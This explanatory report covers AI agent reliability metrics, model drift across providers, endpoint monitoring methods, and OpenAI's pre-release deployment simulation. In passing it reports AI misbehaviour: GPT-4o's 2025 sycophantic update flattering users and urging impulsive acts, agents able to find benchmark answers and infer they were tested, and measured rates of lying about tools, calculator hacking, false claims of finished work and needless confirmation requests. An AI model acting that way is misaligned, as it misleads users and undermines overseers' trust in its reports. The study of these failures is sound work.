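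The group keeps safety out of its overall average to avoid hiding rare catastrophes, but the safety score can hide them too. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks, and no other harm, still scores 0.99. Anyone choosing an agent for risky work should therefore also look at the individual severe violations.

### Measuring stated confidence

Calibration is one of three metrics for predictability. To measure it, the group sorts an agent's attempts into bands by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more attempts, and subtracts the result from 1.

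The group measures discrimination by taking every possible pair of one success and one failure and calculating how often the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 1 means the agent was more confident about the success in every pair, and 0.5 is no better than chance (ties usually count as half). The Brier score combines both qualities. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

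The following invented agents each succeed at eight tasks out of ten.

| Agent | Confidence on the 8 successes | Confidence on the 2 failures | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| D | 95% | 30% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Agents A and B have the same Brier score but are useful for different things. Agent A's figure helps a manager estimate how many of next month's jobs will fail, but not which ones. Agent B's figures are too low for the successes and too high for the failures, but a user who checks every job rated below 50% will catch both failures.

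Agent C always claims certainty, so its calibration and Brier scores both equal its success rate. If it succeeded at nine tasks out of ten while still claiming certainty, both scores would rise to 0.90, but its confidence would be no more informative than before.

### Two years of results

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, scored 0.69, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had the best score, 0.87. Average accuracy on the two benchmarks rose from 17% for Claude 3 Haiku to 75% for Opus 4.5, and to 80% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues consider the improvement in reliability small.

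Whether the rise in the overall reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87 is small depends on how it is measured. Its distance from a perfect score fell by a little under 60%, from 0.31 to 0.13, which is only slightly less than the 70% fall in the failure rate, from 83% to 25%. But about three quarters of the gain in the overall score came from the Brier score, which rose from 0.43 to 0.84. Consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. Since the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy, much of the gain in reliability is the gain in accuracy counted a second time.

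Reliability has risen moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. Agents have a short list of possible actions on the airline tasks, but on GAIA they can search the open web. A different first search can lead an agent to different pages, and the pages can also change between runs.

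Accuracy does not explain all the differences in consistency. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.5 had fairly similar accuracy (63% and 69%), but their outcome consistency was 0.60 and 0.84. After correcting for the small sample of five runs, this means that if someone repeated a question, GPT-5.5 would get a different result about one time in four, and Opus 4.5 about one time in ten. This supports the group's main recommendation, which is to measure consistency separately instead of assuming it from accuracy.

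### How many tasks a user could count on

GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is the score it would get if repeated runs gave mixed results on five of the 26 tasks. This assumes three runs per task, in which case a task scores 1 if all the outcomes agree and 1/9 if they do not. The paper describes five runs per task, but the dashboard's airline figures fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (26 × 3), and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (26 × 5) rounds to it.

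GPT-5.5 had 62 successes and five tasks that it solved on some runs but not others, so it must have solved either 18 or 19 tasks on every run. The same arithmetic works for the scores in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and for the Gemini models on its *Provider* page for Google.

| Model | Release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks solved on all 3 runs | Tasks solved on 1 or 2 runs | Tasks never solved |
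|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 12–15 | 10 | 1–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 19 | 4 | 3 |

Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83. Over the same two years, the number of tasks that the agent solved every time rose from at most three to at least 18. The second change matters far more to an airline deciding what to hand over to an agent, but the consistency score barely reflects it, because a task that always fails scores the same as one that always succeeds.

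The number of uncertain tasks fell much less, from seven to five, so a larger share of the remaining failures are hard to foresee. Claude 3 Haiku failed 62 times, and at least 48 of those failures were on tasks it never solved, which a user could have learned to avoid. GPT-5.5 failed only 16 times, but between 7 and 10 of those failures were on tasks it solved on other runs.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ in outcome consistency by a single task, as do GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so neither gap is evidence of a trend. Three successes in three tries also fall well short of proving that a task is safe to delegate, because an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task on each try will solve it three times in a row 73% of the time.

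### How rising accuracy affects consistency

An agent that almost always succeeds must also have high outcome consistency. For an agent with accuracy a, the lowest possible consistency score is (2a − 1)², which occurs when its chance of success is the same on every task. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

Nearly all the gain in outcome consistency between two Gemini models on GAIA is what higher accuracy would have brought anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 52.5% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.73, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 79.2% and 0.84. The higher accuracy raised the minimum possible consistency score from almost zero to 0.34. If the newer model had been as far along the range from its minimum to 1 as the older one, it would have scored about 0.82.

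Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but they still want to measure reliability separately because current models are far from perfect and researchers keep making the tasks harder. That makes sense for research that aims to find out what makes agents inconsistent. A customer who uses an agent for one fixed job has less reason to care why it became more consistent. If an agent that used to sort 80% of invoices correctly now sorts 99.9% correctly, the customer can rely on it more, even if its errors are just as random as before.

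### Whether models have become better at recognising failure

The group reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models and suggests that developers have trained for it. On the airline tasks, higher accuracy is a simpler explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 59% and a calibration score of 0.60, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 81% and 0.81. An agent with the same accuracy that always claimed total certainty, like agent C in the invented example, would get almost exactly these calibration scores. Discrimination was 0.53 for the older model and 0.52 for the newer one, so their confidence was barely better than chance at separating successes from failures.

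GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini, with a calibration score of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2. If both GPT models were overconfident throughout, these scores imply that average confidence rose from about 87% to about 90%, while accuracy rose from 60% to 79%. Calibration improved mostly because accuracy moved closer to confidence. The group's charts fit this reading, since they show every agent overconfident on the airline tasks and only the newer Claude models making a modest improvement.

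The GAIA results are better evidence that some models adjust their confidence. GPT-5.2 answered only a third of the questions correctly but had a calibration score of 0.81, which it couldn't have got by claiming certainty every time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.97, the best of the 15. The group found its successor, Opus 4.7, consistently underconfident, which appears to explain its lower score of 0.76. That score implies that its confidence was about 24 points below its success rate. A user who trusted those ratings would waste time checking correct answers, which is safer than accepting wrong ones.

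Discrimination, which users need to decide what to check, shows no such upward trend. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on GAIA and from 0.67 to 0.52 on the airline tasks. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA but rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on the airline tasks. That rise is encouraging, but it is based on only 16 failures by GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues think the airline setting may help agents recognize failures because an unhappy customer is a clue that something has gone wrong.

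Discrimination can fall even if newer agents have become better at judging their own work. Older agents often failed in obvious ways, such as by hitting an error and giving up, and could easily rate those attempts low. If newer agents have stopped making such mistakes, their remaining failures are the ones that look like successes, which are harder to rate correctly. Users still get no warning about those failures.

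The way the group asked for confidence also limits what the results can show. The agent gave its rating after it had finished, too late to help anyone decide whether to let it start or to stop a wrong refund. The group used a single prompt and collected only a number, because ordinary customers can use this method with any model. A separate model that reads the record of the work, or one trained on past successes and failures, might give better warnings.

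### Weaknesses in the comparison between old and new

The experiment's temperature settings probably make newer models look worse. The group set the temperature to zero where it could, but ran reasoning models on their default settings. Many older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, therefore ran without random sampling, while several newer ones, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, presumably ran with it. Consistency may have improved more than the published results show. The experiment also overstates how consistent the older models would have been for customers who left the temperature at its usual setting.

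Rabanser and colleagues also corrected an error in their paper. An earlier version reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but its formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs did not all agree. Those figures were in effect the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. Four outside readers noticed the mistake, and the current scores are higher and vary more smoothly.

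GAIA had a more serious fault. Princeton found that agents could get the correct answers from a file in their working folder or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. The folder names also contained the word "GAIA", from which a model could have inferred that it was being tested. The group fixed these problems for the final version. An agent that finds the answer online on one run but not the next would look both more capable and less consistent than it is, so results from before the fix are poor evidence of a trend.

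Errors in a benchmark's answer key also distort the results, by making an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident. When the group removed the flawed airline tasks, calibration improved for almost every model, but only 26 tasks were left, all from one fictional airline. The group also built only one agent around each model for each benchmark, while companies put much effort into the software around a model, including checks that catch errors before they reach a customer. The scores may therefore differ noticeably from those of a well-built commercial product.

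### Larger models, and models since May 2026

Earlier research had already raised the worry that better models may be less reliable. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that larger and more heavily trained chat models were less likely to avoid questions they could not answer and more likely to give plausible wrong answers instead. Those models are now several generations old, and they answered questions in text, without tools.

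The newer results on agents are more favourable to large models. Rabanser and colleagues find that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with size, and that models which reason at length are generally more reliable. But smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. That may be true, but part of the pattern probably comes from the metric. Small models fail many tasks every time, as Claude 3 Haiku did on GAIA, and the metric counts those repeated failures as consistency.

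The newest model on the dashboard is Gemini 3.5 Flash. The group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the dashboard has no scores for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The conclusions therefore cover early 2024 to May 2026 and may not hold for the models people use now.

The airline tasks may no longer be hard enough to measure progress since then. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many model providers, runs a later version of them. According to its *τ²-Bench* page, the company chose this benchmark to compare providers rather than models because models generally already do well on it. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1, then about a year old, was still in first place with 80%. If models released in the year after it cannot beat that score, the limit probably lies in the tasks or their answer keys, and running them again would reveal little about progress.

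A larger test suggests that a newer model can also be worse at routine work. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, gave agents 711 tasks in six fields of work, five times each. The agents had to inspect records, follow a written policy and leave a database in exactly the right state. Toloka's *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.5 did 3 percentage points better than GPT-5.4, but Sol, a GPT-5.6 model, did about 4 points worse than GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, did 7 to 9 points worse.

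These differences in average success do not show whether the agents also became less consistent. But each configuration had more than 3,500 attempts, so the drops are less likely to be due to chance than the one-task differences on the airline benchmark. A company that moved such work from GPT-5.5 to Sol because the newer model scored higher elsewhere could have had more failed jobs.

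## Whether a deployed model stays the same over time

A company's AI service can change even if the company never switches models. This kind of drift became widely known in July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's March version identified them as prime 97.6% of the time, but the June version only 2.4% of the time. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and the result seemed to confirm this.

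### A lost ability or a changed habit

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test containing only primes can't show whether a model can tell primes from composites. A model that labels every number prime scores 100% on it, and one that labels every number composite scores 0%, though neither can tell the two apart.

They gave the models 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March version called nearly all of these prime too, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. The March version often listed the divisors to try, then called the number prime without trying any of them. The change was mostly in which answer the model tended to guess.

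Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The March version had recognised nearly all the primes and about 70% of the composites, but this does not by itself show that it could test whether a number is prime. The researchers drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would also score about 84%.

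Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mainly from a long and expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust afterwards with cheaper training. They accept that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a lost capability. For example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, and the June version had begun to add text around the code. Software that ran these replies directly would have stopped working, even if the code itself was good.

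A measure of drift also needs a baseline, since a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Changes of that size between March and June would have been little evidence of drift.

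### New versions, instructions and settings

The simplest cause of drift is that a provider puts a new model behind an old name. Many providers offer a general name, which they can switch to a newer version at any time, and a dated name, which is supposed to stay fixed. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same general name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

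Requesting a model by a more specific name does not always get the same model for long. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October.

Even a fixed model can behave differently over time, because the software around it can change while the model's name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assurance that it does not update the weights (parameters) or configuration of an existing model. The researchers nevertheless found that one Claude model's answers to moral questions changed under the same name, and that it began refusing two questions about veterinary matters. Some of the measures they tracked did not change, so a single overall score could have hidden the differences.

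Other reports of silent changes are weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as a judge and found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 but none in eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That is too confident, because eight runs made at about the same time could all share a fault in the researchers' setup.

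Providers also change the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told the models in its coding agent, Claude Code, to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but that broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure. The company removed the instruction after four days. In March, it had also lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It reversed that change five weeks later, after users complained.

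Neither change affected customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, which other companies' software connects to. A researcher who tested the models through the API would have found no drift, even though Claude Code had become worse.

### Compression and different hosts

Anyone with enough computers can run an open model, so many companies sell access to the same one. To save money, a host may quantize the model, which means storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The rounded weights take less memory but change the calculations slightly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that a host may also add safety filters, rewrite prompts, change the sampling settings or send some requests to a related model, all without changing the name that customers see.

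Buyers often can't tell what they are getting. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 104 endpoints for 14 open models, where an endpoint is one host's connection to one model. Some hosts declared 16-bit weights, some declared 8-bit or 4-bit weights, and others declared nothing. Prices for the same model differed by up to a factor of thirty.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The best and worst differed by 4.8 points in overall quality and by 9.5 points on a mathematics exam, which is about three of its 30 problems. Some of the difference is probably due to chance, since the highest and lowest of 19 noisy scores would differ even if the endpoints were identical.

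Some sellers may not supply the model they advertise. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 endpoints on 11 platforms that resell access to models and judged that 12 of the endpoints did not match the advertised model. Ten of those 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit, so replacing them with a cheaper model would save the seller the most.

### How Stability Monitor detects a change

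Customers usually see only a service's replies, so they need a way to tell a real change from ordinary variation. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a system for this, called Stability Monitor, in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 short requests by repeating each prompt in a fixed set several times. It converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. All the vectors from one round make up the endpoint's fingerprint.

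To compare two fingerprints, X and Y, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

E = 2 × (average distance between a reply in X and a reply in Y) − (average distance between two replies in X) − (average distance between two replies in Y)

Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a tree, the only replies are "oak" and "elm", and the distance between them is 1. If the endpoint returns "oak" half the time in both rounds, any two replies differ half the time, so E = 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If it returns "oak" 90% of the time in one round and 50% in the next, two replies differ 18% of the time within the first round and 50% of the time within the second round or between rounds, so E = 2 × 0.5 − 0.18 − 0.5 = 0.32. E therefore counts a change in the mix of replies as drift, but not randomness that stays the same from round to round.

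E will differ slightly from zero by chance alone, so the system runs a permutation test. It pools the replies to each prompt from both rounds, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates E. After many such shuffles, it counts how often E was at least as large as the original value. If that happened in only one shuffle in a thousand, the difference between the rounds is unlikely to be due to chance.

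Frequent testing can also produce false alarms. With eight tests a day and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, an endpoint that never changed would be flagged about every two and a half days. Stability Monitor therefore accumulates evidence over successive tests, using a method designed for repeated checks, and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. It then uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

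Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they ran themselves. At the next hourly check, it detected a different model, a newer version, different serving software, and compression from 16 to 8 bits. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Leshin and colleagues also followed Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, across several hosts. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint never changed, while nearly every fingerprint from the host DeepInfra counted as a change. A host that spreads requests over different kinds of machine could produce this pattern, and DeepInfra was probably not updating the model every few hours. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish a series of changes from constant instability. In December the system flagged another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after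 a machine failed.

A large energy distance shows that the replies have changed, but not whether they have become worse. In Project VAIL's *Misbehaving Agents & The Impacts of Extreme Instability*, the team behind the system looked for a practical effect. It repeatedly asked endpoints, at temperature zero, whether they needed an outside reference to answer a given question, as a stand-in for an agent's decision to use a tool. Two endpoints with extremely unstable fingerprints changed their answers more often than other hosts of the same models. Two endpoints are a small sample, but an agent that looks something up on one run and not on the next could easily produce different work.

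### How often services change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored models more cheaply by using the probabilities that some services return for the most likely next tokens. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in those probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

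Of these changes, 34 affected open models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, though their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. When the team asked some of the other companies what had happened, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of the two that declined, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

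Most services do not reveal token probabilities, so the group developed another method that needs only the replies, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). They search for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable, so that an endpoint alternates between them even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens disappears from the replies.

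This method detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. The host Together AI confirmed one of them in its changelog, which shows that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. The two studies used different methods on different endpoints, and both were too short to reveal a trend, so they don't show that drift is becoming more common. They do suggest that, in 2025, an OpenAI model under a fixed name was a safer choice for someone who needed stability than a given open model from a typical host.

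### How OpenAI and Anthropic discovered their own faults

Developers have far more information than outsiders, but they can miss changes too. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

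OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It did not announce the update, which it expected to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, early use and complaints had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

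Anthropic took much longer in the summer of 2025 to find three faults in the systems that run its models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) dates the first to 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread traffic across its servers made this worse, and two days later, in the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

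Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The other sometimes dropped the most likely next token, and a workaround from the previous December had been hiding it.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual ones and did not investigate until late in the month. It fixed the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after the misrouting began, and took two more weeks to extend the fix to every platform. Its tests had missed the three faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's privacy rules kept engineers from freely reading conversations that users had not reported, which slowed the search for the faults.

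OpenAI probably found its problem sooner than Anthropic did because the update went to everyone and changed ordinary conversations. Anthropic's faults affected a minority of requests at any time, so one customer could have problems for a week while another noticed nothing.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks of the live service. But when Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, users again noticed first, and Anthropic says its own use and tests did not initially reproduce the problems. One bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and it lasted 15 days.

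### How long a forecast stays accurate

Many answers stay much the same for weeks despite these possible causes of change. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested whether past answers predict which brands a model will recommend. Żatuchin put 54 questions about business software to Gemini 3.1 Pro in English, Estonian and Finnish, and asked each question three times per round. Each question had four candidate brands, giving 216 question-brand pairs. Żatuchin fixed the forecasts before collecting the answers used to score them.

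The best forecasts were simply the share of earlier answers to a question in which a brand had appeared, kept between 5% and 95%. If a brand had appeared in four of six answers, the forecast for the next answer was 67%. Żatuchin used the Brier score without subtracting it from 1, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The forecasts based on six earlier answers scored 0.026 after 8 hours, 0.027 after 30 days and 0.033 after 52 days.

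Forecasts could do this well because the model was so consistent. For about 200 of the 216 pairs, it either always named a brand or never did, and at least 94.5% of these pairs kept that pattern from each round to the next. None switched between always and never.

The same forecasts did noticeably worse on a smaller Gemini model, scoring 0.079. Forecasts for Gemini 3.1 Pro also became less accurate when the model was instructed to search the web. The study covers only 12 brands and one provider, and Żatuchin founded a company that sells this kind of measurement. The result therefore provides little evidence about agents, which face new situations on every job.

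Opinions drift somewhat more. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score political actions every day in the weeks before the US midterm elections. After 25 days, the scores from Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus had moved by about half a point on average, which was less than the gap between different models on the same day. Scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on one day, most likely because the researchers had changed the order of the questions, so part of the movement was probably not drift.

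In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) looked for changes over time in many models' answers to requests such as naming a tree in one word. Forty-one models answered 31 of these prompts in July and again in September and October. Their pooled answers changed barely more than would be expected by chance, and the most common answer changed for only two prompts. However, pooling could hide changes in individual models if they moved in opposite directions.

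### Retired models and their successors

Customers can keep a stable model indefinitely only if it is open and they run it themselves. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, less than 16 months after its release, according to *Auditing a Moving Target*. Retirement can also prevent researchers from repeating experiments. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that this has happened to part of the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, because both versions of GPT-3.5 it tested are no longer available.

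When a provider retires a model, customers have to move to a successor, which may be worse for their purposes. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between consecutive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by 8 points on average, compared with about 2 points expected by chance, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

Successor models might still be easier to predict if they all changed in the same direction. Parikh tested whether newer models give more conventional answers. The latest version of the census gave 105 models 96 one-word prompts, eight times each. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

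Each model's score is its average surprisal, which measures how unusual its answers are compared with the other models' answers. An answer that half of the others give has a surprisal of 1 bit, an answer that a quarter give has 2 bits, and each further halving adds a bit. A low score means that someone who knew the other models' answers could often guess the model's own.

Across 58 models from six providers, surprisal tended to fall with each release, but the correlation was weak, at −0.27. Providers release both large and small models, so a difference in size can look like a trend over time. Google's releases, for example, run from the large Gemini 2.5 Pro to the small Gemini 3.6 Flash. When Parikh compared large models only with large ones and small with small, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

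GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional within their size groups. Claude models did too through Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest surprisal of all 105 models, at 1.00 bit. But several later Claude models were less conventional, including Claude Fable 5 at 1.76 bits and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, so extending the earlier trend would have given wrong forecasts of their answers.

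## Whether behaviour in use can be forecast before release

Żatuchin's forecasts concerned a model that people were already using. A developer about to release a new model has no record of its use, and ordinary safety tests are a poor substitute. OpenAI builds some of its tests from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so these tests measure how a model responds to hard cases but not how often such cases occur. In one of them, GPT-5.4 gave disallowed replies to 21% of the harassment prompts, but only about 0.06% of its replies in real ChatGPT use broke the harassment rules.

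OpenAI has begun to replay old conversations with new models before release, a method it calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who all work at OpenAI, compared forecasts of misbehaviour for three of the company's models with the rates in real use.

### Replaying old conversations

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, the team used ChatGPT conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, from which software had removed names and other identifying details. The team picked user messages at random, deleted everything after them and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. For example, a user might have asked for the cheapest of three hotels, received a wrong answer from GPT-5.2 and complained. GPT-5.4 would then reply to the complaint, with the earlier messages as context.

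Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as sexual material or help with violence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that the grader flags. A separate automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.

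After release, the team ran the same graders on about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations and compared the resulting rates with its forecasts. It also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only retrospectively. Replayed conversations have the advantage of not looking like tests. GPT-5.2 classed about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the items in ordinary test sets.

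### Multiplicative error

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast by how many times too high or too low it was:

multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across its forecasts, so about half had an error of 1.5 or less. The error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. For example, if OpenAI forecasts 2 cases per 100,000 replies, an actual rate of either 3 or 1.33 gives an error of 1.5.

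Measuring forecast error as a ratio works well when rates differ widely. For GPT-5.4, they ranged from about 2 per 100,000 replies for reasoning that mentions being tested to 322 for made-up facts. An error of 5 per 100,000 would hardly matter for made-up facts, but it would be enormous for a rate of 2. However, a ratio doesn't show how many people an error affects. A forecast of 2 when the rate is 3 is off by the same ratio as a forecast of 200 when the rate is 300, but over ten million replies, the first means 100 more cases than expected and the second means 10,000 more.

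For rare misbehaviour, a 1.5-fold error may be due to chance alone. At a rate of 2 per 100,000, a simulation of 200,000 replies contains four cases on average. Even a flawless simulation would give two or fewer cases, or six or more, about 45% of the time, and either result is at least a 1.5-fold error. The team adds half a case to every count because a count of zero would make the ratio infinite.

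### Whether simulation beats last time's rates

The best-known result, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, is that OpenAI correctly predicted 92% of the time whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. This figure covers only disallowed content, and only cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There were 13 such cases across the three releases, and the simulation got 12 right. Nine of the 13 came from the two releases for which the team made its predictions after release.

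The tests built from difficult prompts got only 7 of the 13 right. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where every model passed every test prompt, so the tests predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the tests got 7. The simulation still looks better, and a test that no model fails is useless for forecasting, but the gap is smaller than across all 13, where the scores were 92% and 54%.

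Reusing the previous model's rates is a much stronger baseline. It requires no simulation, and for GPT-5.4 it worked about as well as the simulation. The examples below include some of the best and worst forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
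| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 21 | 3.2 |

Over all 20 kinds, the median error is about 1.5 for both methods. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates (on a logarithmic scale) across the three releases. This correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the old rates.

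The simulation came closer to the actual rate than assuming no change did for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour. OpenAI emphasises the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11. This comparison is unfair because it includes only cases where assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor, and excludes all those where it is right to within that factor. Nobody knows before release which rates will change, so the fair comparison covers all 20 kinds.

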